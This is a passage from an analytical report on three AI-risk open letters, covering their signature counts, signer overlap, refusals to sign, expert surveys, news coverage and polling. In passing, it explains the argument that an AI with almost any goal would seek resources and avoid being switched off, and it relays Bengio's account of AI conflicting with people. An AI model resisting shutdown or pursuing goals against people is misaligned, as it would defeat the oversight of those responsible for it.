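The total passed 29,000 within days, according to the conservative student organisation Turning Point USA. It had reached 32,214 when Zvi wrote about the statement, and over 50,000 when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. At the end of October the institute reported "almost 65,000" in the text of its newsletter and "over 65,000" in the headline.

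After that the record becomes confusing, because the Future of Life Institute has two websites with different totals. On 26 July 2026 its site for the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from Ekō's parallel petition, while its main site had 134,015. The main site already had the higher figure in June, so the difference can't be explained by a sudden jump in signatures that summer.

The lower number may be old. It is only about 6,400 above the end-of-October total, which would fit a date in early November 2025. The higher one may also include names from other partners, although the institute mentions only Ekō. Neither explanation for the difference of 62,625 names is confirmed. The higher total also did not change between June and 3 August 2026. An open form on a well-known site would probably have gained at least one name by then, so 134,015 is probably another stored number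 rather than a live count.

It is also unclear who checked the 5,000 names collected through Ekō's own form. Someone who signed on both sites could be counted twice unless the two organisations compared their lists.

| Statement | Date | Count | What the figure appears to include | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 28 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Displayed names, a few of them false | Daily Nous |
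| Pause letter | 31 March 2023 | over 1,800 | Displayed names | Reuters |
| Pause letter | 31 March 2023 | over 30,000 | Submitted names | Akhil |
| Pause letter | Within two months | over 50,000 | Probably submitted names | Struckman and Kupiec |
| Pause letter | 22 March 2024 | over 30,000 | Probably checked names | Aguirre |
| Pause letter | 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Website total, in another site's copy | Future of Life Institute |
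| Pause letter | 3 August 2026 | 31,810 | Website total, probably an old one | Future of Life Institute |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | about 350 | Checked names | DailyAI |
| Extinction statement | October 2024 | probably over 600 | Estimate from the length of the list | Center for AI Safety |
| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | over 800 | Notable signers | The Nation Thailand |
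| Superintelligence statement | Evening of 22 October 2025 | over 15,000 | Notable and public signers | Future of Life Institute |
| Superintelligence statement | End of October 2025 | almost 65,000 | Notable and public signers | Future of Life Institute |
| Superintelligence statement | 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | Includes 5,000 from Ekō; possibly an old total | Future of Life Institute |
| Superintelligence statement | June and August 2026 | 134,015 | Partners' share not stated | Future of Life Institute |

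### How online petitions grow

Most online petitions gain their signatures very early. In *Rapid Rise and Decay in Petition Signing* (2017), Taha Yasseri, Scott Hale and Helen Margetts tracked about 20,000 petitions on the British government's website and 1,800 on the White House's, hour by hour. More than 99% of the British petitions did not reach the 10,000 signatures needed for an official reply.

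They modelled growth as multiplication, on the theory that existing signers spread the word to new ones. If *N* is the number of signatures after *t* hours, then on average

$$N_t = N_{t-1}\,(1+\mu_t)$$

The outreach factor, *μ*, is the number of new signatures in an hour as a share of those already there. It fell to 0.1% after about 10 hours in Britain and 30 hours in the United States, and a typical petition's outcome was practically settled after a day or two.

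Suppose a petition starts with 1,000 names and grows by 50% in its first hour, and its percentage growth rate then halves every hour. It will have about 2,310 names after five hours and will never reach 2,400. If the organisers line up 2,000 names at the start instead, every later figure doubles, even though the text and the readers' opinions are the same.

The pause letter roughly follows this pattern. If 50,000 is an accurate count of submissions over the first two months, about three fifths of them arrived in the first few days. Signing of the superintelligence statement also slowed sharply, from around 7,000 names a day until the end of October to about 300 a day until the following June, if the figure of 134,015 is right. But those slower months still produced more than half of the total, which would be unusual for a petition that nobody was promoting.

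In *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website* (2013), Hale, Margetts and Yasseri followed more than 8,000 petitions on an older British site. The first day's signatures helped predict the final total, and daily growth was mostly tiny, with a few enormous bursts. A mention on television or an email to a large mailing list could cause such a burst in a petition of any age. The institute promoted its statement in similar ways several times. Its October newsletter asked more than 60,000 subscribers to sign and share the statement, and recommended a YouTube video that urged viewers to do the same.

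The institute's own audience had also grown since March 2023, when it had just over 25,000 newsletter subscribers and asked them to sign the pause letter. If signatures had risen in proportion to subscribers, the pause letter's 31,810 would have become about 76,000 by October 2025, even if people were no more willing to sign. Most signers probably never read the newsletter, so this isn't a serious estimate of what the statement should have collected, but it shows that a larger audience could account for much of the increase.

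The layout of a website affects which petitions get signatures. In *How Digital Design Shapes Political Participation* (2018), Hale, Margetts, Yasseri and Peter John compared signing before and after the British government's petition site began listing trending petitions on its home page. The total number of signatures per day did not change detectably, but the most popular petitions gained signatures at the expense of the others. Some visitors had therefore come to the site looking for something to sign and chose from what it showed them.

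### Names collected through partners

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute and its allies relied even more on distribution. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a long document about keeping people in charge of AI. The organisations behind it include Ekō and the campaign groups ControlAI and Pause AI. Among many other demands, it repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence, with the same two conditions. Ekō writes in *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* that the declaration's creators asked it to help make this "the largest public campaign on AI in history".

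Ekō offers the same declaration under different headlines. The main page attacks billionaires "like Elon Musk and Sam Altman". Another version, "Say No To Reckless AI", asks visitors to sign if they agree that AI should adapt to humanity, not the reverse. A visitor could easily sign because of that slogan and miss the clause on superintelligence further up the page. It would therefore be a mistake to add Ekō's signatures to the superintelligence statement's total, and many people may have signed both.

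Both forms ask for an email address, a full name and a country, and Ekō tells signers that it will keep them updated about this and similar campaigns. Ekō can therefore also use the signatures to contact people about its next petition, much as the antislavery organisers Carpenter describes used their lists.

Campaigners often add tags to a web address to see which link brought each visitor. Tags in the sharing link on the "Reckless AI" page mark visitors as coming from social media and identify the campaign and that version of the appeal. A saved address for the main page has a tag marking it as a link from an Instagram profile. Ekō is evidently measuring which channels and slogans bring in signers. These tags aren't evidence of paid advertising, because sharing a link or clicking one in an Instagram profile is free. Whether Ekō also paid to promote the declaration is unknown.

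A Change.org petition shows how little the wording can achieve without an audience. *Sign If You Agree*, created on 25 August 2026, supports the same declaration and uses the same phrase about the largest campaign in history. An archived copy has two signatures, which is what a petition gets before anybody has shared it. The copy may date from the petition's first hours, so it isn't a fair measure of the final total.

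The Center for AI Safety has also moved from a selective list to mass collection. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* invites the public to call for a "global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign's leaders are online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total, counting people more than once if they subscribe to several of the creators. If one in every 2,200 of those subscriptions led to a signature, Team Human would have more names than the superintelligence statement. Such a total could be an achievement in organising, but it would not show that worry about AI had increased since 2025.

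### Which counts can be compared

The fairest comparison of public support for the pause letter and the superintelligence statement is from their first few days, when each had an open form, heavy news coverage and roughly 30,000 names. The superintelligence statement's latest total is about four times the pause letter's, but most of that lead came after the first few days, while the institute and its partners were still promoting it. It was therefore not obviously more popular with the people who first came across it. The comparison is still rough because the pause letter's 30,000 names were unchecked submissions, and it is unclear whether the superintelligence statement's early names were too. The pause letter was also 20 times as long, which may have put off some people who broadly agreed with it.

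Comparing the 350 launch signers of the extinction statement with the 800 of the superintelligence statement makes some sense because the organisers of both assembled their lists before release. The comparison is mainly useful for judging how widely each group recruited, and the institute behind the superintelligence statement had a far larger pool because it looked well beyond scholars. The pause letter's 1,100 is not comparable because its form had already leaked and pranksters were filling it in.

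The closed list of 350 names can't be compared with 134,015 open signatures, and the rise from 31,810 in one open campaign to 134,015 in the next doesn't show that public concern has quadrupled. To support a claim like that, the institute would need to publish daily totals for both campaigns, separate submitted names from confirmed ones, and record how many people each mailing and partner reached.

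## Who signed, who declined and what reasons they gave

Organisers chose most of the notable signers, so the mix of names on a statement depends on whom they approached as well as on who agreed. The notable signers of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 statement were mostly professors and technology founders. Two months later, the heads of three leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. None of those three signed the institute's 2025 statement, but evangelical leaders, actors and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff did.

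### The signers by group

*List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog post, reproduces the first few hundred names on the pause letter. After famous signatories such as Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, most are professors, many of them in physics, philosophy or other fields outside AI. Six of the first 100 signatories are from the Future of Life Institute itself. Five of the first 400 are from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, which published his reasons for signing in *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*. The list has few politicians. The best known is Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020.

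The extinction statement has more signatories who are AI scientists at companies, and more with experience of other dangerous technologies. The Center for AI Safety puts 50 names at the top, labelling 29 as AI scientists and 21 as other notable figures. The 21 include a US congressman, a former UN disarmament chief and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Further down the list are a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the musician Grimes and several journalists. One of the journalists, Brent Goff, was chief news anchor at the German broadcaster DW, which also reported on the statement.

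| Group | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | Bengio, Russell, Barto | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Barto | Hinton, Bengio, Russell |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | None |
| Other business leaders | Musk, Wozniak, Mostaque | Suleyman, Mostaque, Gates | Wozniak, Branson |
| Staff of the three companies | Three at DeepMind | About 100 | None named at launch |
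| Politicians | Andrew Yang | Ted Lieu, Kersti Kaljulaid | Mary Robinson |
| National security figures | None prominent | Andy Weber, Mark Beall | Mike Mullen, Susan Rice, Mark Beall |
| Religious figures | None prominent | Peter Prove | Paolo Benanti, Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim |
| Entertainers | None prominent | Grimes, Ramy Youssef | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am |
| Media figures | None prominent | Brent Goff | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |

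The names in the table are examples. Those for the superintelligence statement come from its launch press release, in which Hardin described the coalition as politically diverse. The two media figures he singled out, Bannon and Beck, are both on the American right. Signatories such as Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, provided the political balance.

Hardin also counted five Nobel laureates. Only Geoffrey Hinton won the prize for work on AI. Frank Wilczek and John Mather are physicists, Daron Acemoglu is an economist who has studied automation, and Beatrice Fihn led a campaign against nuclear weapons when it won the peace prize. Their support is evidence that people well outside computer science share the worry, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

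A varied list can be more convincing than a uniform one, because people who disagree about most things are less likely to have copied each other's opinions. But variety requires only one or two willing people from each group, and a determined organiser could find them even if only 1% of evangelical leaders and 1% of retired admirals favoured a ban.

The 2025 signers also gave very different reasons. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was concerned about human rights. Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines dangerous and immoral. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads", which ordinary chatbots and video apps could do without superintelligence.

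Several signers nonetheless made the same argument, that people can get the benefits of AI from controllable tools and don't need superintelligence. Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". The institute also made this argument in the release. The signers might have picked it up from the campaign, which would be a small sign of persuasion. But the similarity could also come from press officers, who often help supporters with their quotations and publish the ones that suit them.

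### Company leaders and their staff

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement but did not sign either of the other two. The online guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* states more broadly that Musk was the only AI company leader who signed the pause letter and that all the major company leaders signed the extinction statement.

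Both claims are overstated. As Kahn reported, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, another AI lab, had also signed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety itself noted that Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement. The guide's remaining claim, that no AI company leader had signed the superintelligence statement by October 2025, is consistent with Max Tegmark's account of his unsuccessful invitations.

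Pranksters added Altman's name to the pause letter in March 2023, and he signed the extinction statement himself in May. They also added Bill Gates to the pause letter, and he is now near the top of the extinction statement's list. Gates may have signed the statement after May, since he is not in that position on a copy of the Center for AI Safety's page from 31 May.

Altman had spoken about the danger before either statement. In a January 2023 interview, which Fortune (2023) quoted that summer, he said the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". His signature in May is therefore good evidence that he already agreed, at least with the idea that AI could be catastrophic.

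The two statements differ just as much in how many ordinary employees signed. When the pause letter had 1,125 names, The Decoder, a technology news site, found three DeepMind researchers and one Google developer on it but nobody from OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's list has more than 60 people from Google DeepMind, at least 29 from OpenAI and 15 from Anthropic, counting executives. All three DeepMind researchers from the pause letter also signed it.

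Employees had two good reasons to prefer the second text. It didn't ask their employer to stop anything, and their chief executive had signed it. The lists don't show how much each reason mattered, because none of the three chief executives signed a demand for a pause, and none refused to sign a statement that his staff signed in large numbers. Meta comes closest to a test, because its leaders didn't sign. Only two people on the Center's list give Meta as their employer, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. This is consistent with employees following their leaders, but the Center may also have had fewer contacts at Meta, or Meta's researchers may have been less worried.

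Unlike Altman, who signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, Musk signed the pause letter but does not seem to be on the extinction list. Two co-founders of his company xAI are on it. It is unclear whether the Center asked him to sign. He had warned about AI for years, so his absence is poor evidence that he disagreed.

### People on more than one list

Bengio and Stuart Russell signed all three statements, as did Tristan Harris, who runs the Center for Humane Technology. Mostaque signed both 2023 statements. Hinton signed the last two, and Harari signed the first and third. At least six of the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 had also signed the extinction statement, including Amodei, John Schulman and Neel Nanda.

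The overlap goes far beyond famous people. Of the first 100 entries on the early copy of the pause letter's list, at least 35 are also on the extinction list. The figure is 30 for the next 100 entries and 17 for the 100 after that. So at least 65 of the first 199 people, or about a third, signed both. (One of the first 200 entries is a duplicate.)

If the Center had picked 600 names at random from 30,000 professors and AI researchers, it would have included only about four of those 199 people. The Center evidently drew on many of the same networks as the Future of Life Institute, or even on the institute's published list. The overlap is highest near the top of that list, where the institute put the people it knew best.

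Biologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark one catch, put the fish back and see what share of a second catch has marks. If the second catch contains few marked fish, the lake must be large. Taking the extinction list to be about 600 names long, the same method gives

$$N \approx \frac{199 \times 600}{65} \approx 1{,}800$$

The two organisers were effectively drawing from an estimated pool of 1,800 people. The method assumes that everyone in the pool is equally likely to be on each list. This is plainly false here, because well-connected people are more likely to be on both, which makes the estimate too low. The number of people willing to sign was probably much larger than 1,800. But a figure this small suggests that the organisers mostly reached the same people twice, so the second list added less new support than its length implied.

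The overlap between the two lists supports the view that people who signed the extinction statement already agreed with it. Those who had signed the pause letter in March were already worried about losing control of AI before the Center released its statement in May. The evidence for prior agreement is weaker for the pause letter, because no earlier list can show what its signers thought beforehand.

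Some people signed one of the 2023 texts and criticised the other. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, signed the pause letter and later questioned, in a paper he co-wrote, whether avoiding extinction was an urgent priority. Shiri Dori-Hacohen objected when the pause letter cited her research, but she signed the extinction statement. Counting everyone on both lists as people who fear AI would hide these disagreements.

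### What early signers of the pause letter told two students

In the spring of 2023 two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed, for a paper in a data science course. They emailed the first 100 signers whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signers with a connection to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 responses (26%). They spoke to 21 signers, and the others could fill in one of two online forms.

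Almost none of these 37 signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Some thought a pause was the wrong step. Perilli did not want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing", although the letter's main demand was a halt to training. A government would have been wrong to read most of these signatures as support for a moratorium.

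Most of them also did not believe the letter's apocalyptic scenario. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, who wanted to deal with present dangers first. Signers brought up voice-cloning fraud, propaganda, lost jobs, badly paid data workers and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the release of systems that nobody understands "just bad engineering". These answers suggest that the signers already shared the letter's broad wish for caution, rather than its specific claims. None of the signers Struckman and Kupiec quote says the letter changed their mind.

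A few signers barely agreed with the text. Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, explained how people could sign despite such objections. He had considered the letter as a whole and found that "on average the sentiment" matched his own beliefs.

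Many signed because they wanted attention for the subject. Baeza-Yates thought the request was mistaken but signed because such prominent names might give it an impact on the public. Perilli considered the letter the only way to get so much media coverage and interest from regulators. This supports the view that signatories wanted publicity, but not the usual cynical version of it, since these professors gained little for themselves. James Koppel, a software researcher, hoped to persuade people and would have done a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously".

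Other signers were thinking about the AI companies. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause unlikely, partly because the companies didn't trust each other to stop. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist in Vancouver, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". This resembles the coordination-signal reading, except that the signers were outsiders offering the companies an excuse rather than insiders revealing their own views. Reiner believed the companies had slowed down but admitted this was impossible to know.

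Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge their "exceptionally small sample size" and "unabashed sampling bias". About three in ten of their emails went to people chosen for their MIT connections, and 106 of the 143 recipients did not reply. People with reservations to explain may have been more likely to respond. The paper also reports many results as "almost none" or "a large majority" instead of as numbers. Even if 37 randomly chosen signers had all expected no pause, up to 8% of early signers could still have expected one.

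Hindsight may also have affected the answers, because most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when the signers could already see that the labs were not pausing. People who had hoped for a pause in March might have preferred to remember having been realistic. The early signers whom the institute approached personally may also differ from the tens of thousands who later found the web form. The study is strong evidence that signers of the same letter can hold very different views, since even a few clear cases are enough to show this, but it is weak evidence of how common each view was.

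At least six of the people Struckman and Kupiec thank by name are also on the extinction list. Rosman's signature is consistent with his telling them that humanity might "only have one shot at getting something right". Vardi's is more surprising. He may have changed his mind after the interview, or thought that a distant danger could deserve priority too. Koppel's name does not seem to be on the list, although he argued that a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

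### The missing denominator

None of the three organisers' lists includes the number of people who declined or ignored an invitation to sign. Without that number or a survey, a long list of experts is compatible with almost any level of support among experts in general.

Suppose 100 professors sign a statement, in a field with 10,000 professors:

| Share of the field that agrees | Professors who agree | Share of those who must sign to produce 100 names |
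|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 60% | 6,000 | 1.7% |

The published list would look the same whether half of a statement's supporters signed it or fewer than one in 50 did. Half might sign if the field's few worried professors all know each other and the organiser writes to each of them. The share might be below one in 50 if most supporters never hear of the statement.

Suppose instead that the organiser wrote to 200 professors chosen at random. If 2% of the field agreed, only about four of them would be likely to sign, while if 60% agreed, up to about 120 might. A hundred signatures would then practically rule out the lower figure. We would learn very little from the same hundred signatures if the organiser had written to 200 people she already expected to agree, as campaigners usually do.

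Publishing the number of invitations would help only if readers also knew how the organiser chose the recipients, though it would still be useful for understanding individual absences. The Decoder noticed that Gary Marcus was missing from the extinction list at its launch, although he had signed the pause letter and had just asked the US Senate for more regulation of AI. Marcus could have refused, missed the email or never received one.

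### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey that puts the same question to a whole field can show how many people were asked as well as how many agreed. Katja Grace and colleagues ran one in autumn 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, responded.

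The median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, or 10% in one version of the question. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. 38% would be around 1,050 respondents, three times the number of people who had signed the extinction statement when it was released. So the Center's 350 signatories were not a tiny fringe, and it could probably have collected many more researchers' names.

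The number of researchers surveyed is known, but 85% of them did not answer. Suppose 38% of respondents put the risk at 10% or higher. The share among everyone surveyed would then be about 6% if all the non-respondents put the risk below 10%, and about 91% if none of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but researchers who think the question silly may well have ignored the email more often. Grace also signed the extinction statement. Unlike the organisers of the statements, though, she and her colleagues published the response rate and the exact questions, so critics can judge the bias.

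Grace's earlier survey, in the summer of 2022, had 738 respondents and a 17% response rate. Its median estimate of extinction risk was also 5%. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and both 2023 statements came out. If those statements had persuaded a large part of the field that extinction was likely, the median should have risen. A smaller effect could easily go undetected, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10% and many of the respondents were different.

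These surveys are out of date, since AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Many experts apparently share the campaigners' concern without knowing one of their main arguments for it.

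Field's survey is too small to settle how widespread the concern is, since a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A catastrophe also need not mean extinction. None of these surveys can show how many researchers support the superintelligence statement, because a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction could support a prohibition, or could think that careful companies should continue because careless ones would.

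### Why people declined

The best-known objections to the pause letter concerned the pause itself. Altman thought the letter was too imprecise about where to pause. Fortune remarked that the 22-word statement he signed in May hardly had more nuance, though that statement did not call for a pause. Hinton and BCS, the British computing society, both thought a pause was unrealistic, but of the two, only Hinton agreed that AI threatened humanity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the letter's premise.

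Hinton and Perilli both worried about AI, and neither expected the labs to stop. Hinton declined to sign because he would not endorse a demand he thought hopeless, while Perilli signed, treating the demand as a way to get attention. A count of signatures puts them on opposite sides, even though they had similar doubts that a pause would happen.

People are less likely to sign something they don't fully agree with when the statement is short, but it still happens. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, signed the extinction statement and soon afterwards wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the statement's comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which he saw as dangers that deserve serious attention without panic. His name stayed on the list. Since he misjudged a single sentence, some signers of the 600-word letter probably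 overlooked parts of it.

LeCun's absence from the extinction list is easier to interpret because he had been publicly dismissing such fears. He shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of research, so Hinton and Bengio, who both signed, could not claim to speak for everyone with their expertise. The absence of Meta's other leaders is harder to explain. They may have agreed with LeCun or seen no benefit in signing. Meta was also releasing its models for others to use freely, and tighter rules could have threatened that policy.

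People who declined to sign the superintelligence statement had at least three reasons. Dean Ball thought a prohibition would lead to a dangerous monopoly. Some safety researchers agreed with the text but did not want the public exposure, and someone at a leading company reportedly feared for their career. The heads of the American AI companies also turned down Tegmark's invitation, but signing would have meant calling for a ban on something their own companies were trying to build. Even a chief executive who privately favoured a worldwide ban might have refused, because investors and staff could have taken the signature as a promise to stop first.

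## How the news covered the statements and whether public opinion moved

Most people who heard about the three statements probably saw a headline, a short article or a television clip that mentioned a few signers, and very few are likely to have read the full lists of names. Journalists therefore chose which signatures the public noticed. If a statement persuaded anyone who hadn't signed it, it most likely did so through news coverage.

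### Counting the stories

Nobody seems to have published a count of the news stories about each statement, but the organisers have listed outlets that covered them. The Center for AI Safety lists eleven for the extinction statement, including BBC News, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, and notes that the New York Times put the story on its front page. The Future of Life Institute names six for the superintelligence statement, including the Associated Press, Fox and CBS, and adds "and more". The lengths of these lists don't show which statement got more coverage, because both lists are selections and one Associated Press story may run in hundreds of newspapers.

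The front-page placement is stronger evidence, because editors have room for only a few stories there. The institute does not claim similar placement for its 2025 statement, and in 2023 it wrote only that the pause letter had drawn intense coverage. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, rates the extinction statement as the most successful of these efforts at getting attention but gives no coverage figures.

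A fair count of the coverage would use the same outlets, search rule and two-week window after each release. The tools for such a count already exist. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, and found 921,057 links to articles about AI from six countries. They kept only the outlets on a list compiled by Media Cloud, another news research project, which left 178,172 links. But they could download only 31,252 of those articles, or 17.5%, because the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls. A researcher could probably count headlines about the three statements fairly easily, but would find it much harder to read enough of the articles to say what share dealt with false names or company motives.

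The researcher would also have to decide how to count reprints. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 15,539 articles and removed 4,827 of them as duplicates or near-duplicates. Reprints don't add variety to the coverage, but they reach more readers, so it would be best to report the count with and without them. The total volume of AI news matters too. In the same study, it rose from 132 articles a month before ChatGPT's release to 842 a month afterwards, so a hundred stories about a letter in one month would have been most of the AI news before the release but only a small part of it afterwards.

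A second two-week window, six months after each release, would show how long the coverage lasted. The pause letter had an advantage here because its demand had a deadline, while the other two statements gave reporters no date to follow up on. When the six months were up, The Guardian and others had a reason to ask Max Tegmark what had happened.

### The names in the headlines

Without a count, individual headlines give some idea of how the coverage differed, though they aren't a representative sample. Elon Musk was the name most closely associated with the pause letter. Reuters called it a "Musk-backed campaign" in the headline of its story about the researchers who objected to being cited. Some broadcasters also interviewed signers about their reasons, including Stuart Russell on CNN and Gary Marcus on CNBC. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that studies public awareness of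 existential risks, later tested both items on viewers.

Two months later, headlines about the Center for AI Safety's statement focused on the signers' jobs. The New York Times attributed the warning to "Industry Leaders", DW to "Top AI executives" and the Los Angeles Times to "Prominent AI leaders". The statement made news because people were warning about a technology they were building themselves, which also made critics suspicious.

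In October 2025, Bloomberg, Gizmodo and the Marketing AI Institute put Prince Harry in their headlines. The Gizmodo and Marketing AI Institute headlines also named Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Semafor's short article *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) used photographs of Prince Harry, will.i.am and Bannon, and named no AI researchers.

The institute had planned a somewhat different emphasis. The summary at the top of Hardin's press release names ten signers, beginning with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but not Prince Harry, who appears further down as a digital safety advocate. In its newsletter, the institute asked who would have predicted that Bannon and Susan Rice would sign the same letter. Because those two come from opposite sides of American politics, their pairing is better evidence of broad agreement than the more entertaining pairing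 of Bannon with a British prince.

This could matter for persuasion. The organisers hoped the lists would show readers that serious experts were worried, and a reader who remembers only Prince Harry has not learned that. But he may have attracted people who would not have opened an article about computer scientists. An editor could test what readers learn by showing them the same article under one of two headlines, one naming Prince Harry and the other Hinton, and then asking who is worried about superintelligence.

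| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of prominence | Television interviews with signers | New York Times front page | National broadcasters and news agencies |
| Signers in headlines | Musk | "Industry leaders", Sam Altman | Prince Harry, Bannon, Hinton |
| Disputes in the coverage | False names, unwilling citations, Musk's motives | Executives' motives, neglect of present harms | Unlikely allies, whether a ban could work |
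| Reason to return to the story | Six-month deadline | None in the text | None in the text |

The pause letter probably had the largest share of stories about disputes, because false signatures and complaints from researchers it cited gave reporters something new within days. Critics of the extinction statement had to argue about motives, which was an old subject by then. Only a count of the stories could confirm this ranking.

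Reporters also had to explain what the short statements left out. DW, for instance, spent much of its article about the extinction statement on Bengio's account of how an AI could come into conflict with people, which the Center for AI Safety had discussed in a post shortly before the release. Somebody might give the AI a harmful goal or specify a good goal badly. The AI might pursue its goal in ways that did great damage, or competition between AI systems might favour selfish ones. DW's readers saw this argument as well as a list of names, so if any of them changed their minds, the signatures may have done no more than get Bengio's argument into the news.

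### Warnings after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues come closest to measuring the tone of the coverage. They analysed 5,846 articles mentioning AI, published in the year to 31 May 2023 by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. They used software to label the 49,120 sentences about AI with "frames", which are standard types of situation that particular words bring to mind. The verb "warn", for instance, evokes the "Warning" frame. Relative to the amount of text, this frame was about three times as common after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as before.

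Two people also read 400 sentences about danger and judged what role AI played in them. One considered AI the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. So the change in tone was real and does not depend on how the software handles one verb.

The study doesn't show that the 2023 statements caused this change. The period after ChatGPT's release lasted 26 weeks, and the pause letter was public for only the last nine. The extinction statement appeared a day before the data end. If warnings had stayed at their old level until the letter came out, and articles had appeared at a steady rate, warnings would have had to be nearly seven times as common in the last nine weeks to average three times their old level over the whole period. That isn't impossible, but the release of GPT-4 and Hinton's departure from Google fell in the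 same few months and could also have contributed.

The frame also includes every other kind of warning, and one of the study's own examples is about artists who warn against using AI-generated images. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, much of the change came from worries about specific misuse, such as fraud, and much of the rest from vague references to danger. They left out sites that require a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, and so missed the most prominent known story about the extinction statement. They don't claim to have shown that anything, even ChatGPT, caused the change. Weekly figures would be more useful for judging the letter's effect, because a jump at the end of March, mainly in articles that mentioned the letter, would suggest that it had contributed.

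Extinction also remained a fairly small part of AI news over a longer period. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted these into six categories, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. This doesn't rule out a few days of very heavy coverage of extinction in the spring of 2023.

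### Polls that quoted the statements

YouGov (2023) ran the first large poll about the pause letter on 3 April 2023, within a week of the letter's release. It told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those polled, 69% supported a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development" and 13% opposed it.

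The question mentioned only people who favoured a pause, which could have pushed respondents towards agreeing. YouGov tested this the following week by polling 1,000 adult citizens, each of whom saw one of three versions at random. Support for a pause was 57% when the question didn't mention the letter, 61% with the original wording, and 60% when the question also said that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research.

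This experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of how a list of signers affects public opinion, and the effect was small. About 333 people saw each version, so differences of seven or eight points could easily arise by chance. The true effect of mentioning the signers might be zero, and it is unlikely to be much more than ten points. Some people who saw the plain version must have already known about the letter, which would make the difference smaller. The original wording mentioned both the signers and their fears, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

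The same wording produced 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a larger difference than the one between versions of the wording. For the second poll, YouGov changed the preceding questions and surveyed citizens instead of all adults. Either change might have affected the answers, or some of the initial enthusiasm might have faded.

The two polls also allow a rough test of whether reading about the letter makes people more worried. In the first, YouGov asked about concern over human extinction just after describing the letter. In the second, it asked about concern first so that the letter could not influence the answers. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov also changed other things between the polls, but the results show no sign that reading about the concerns of 1,000 technology leaders made people more worried.

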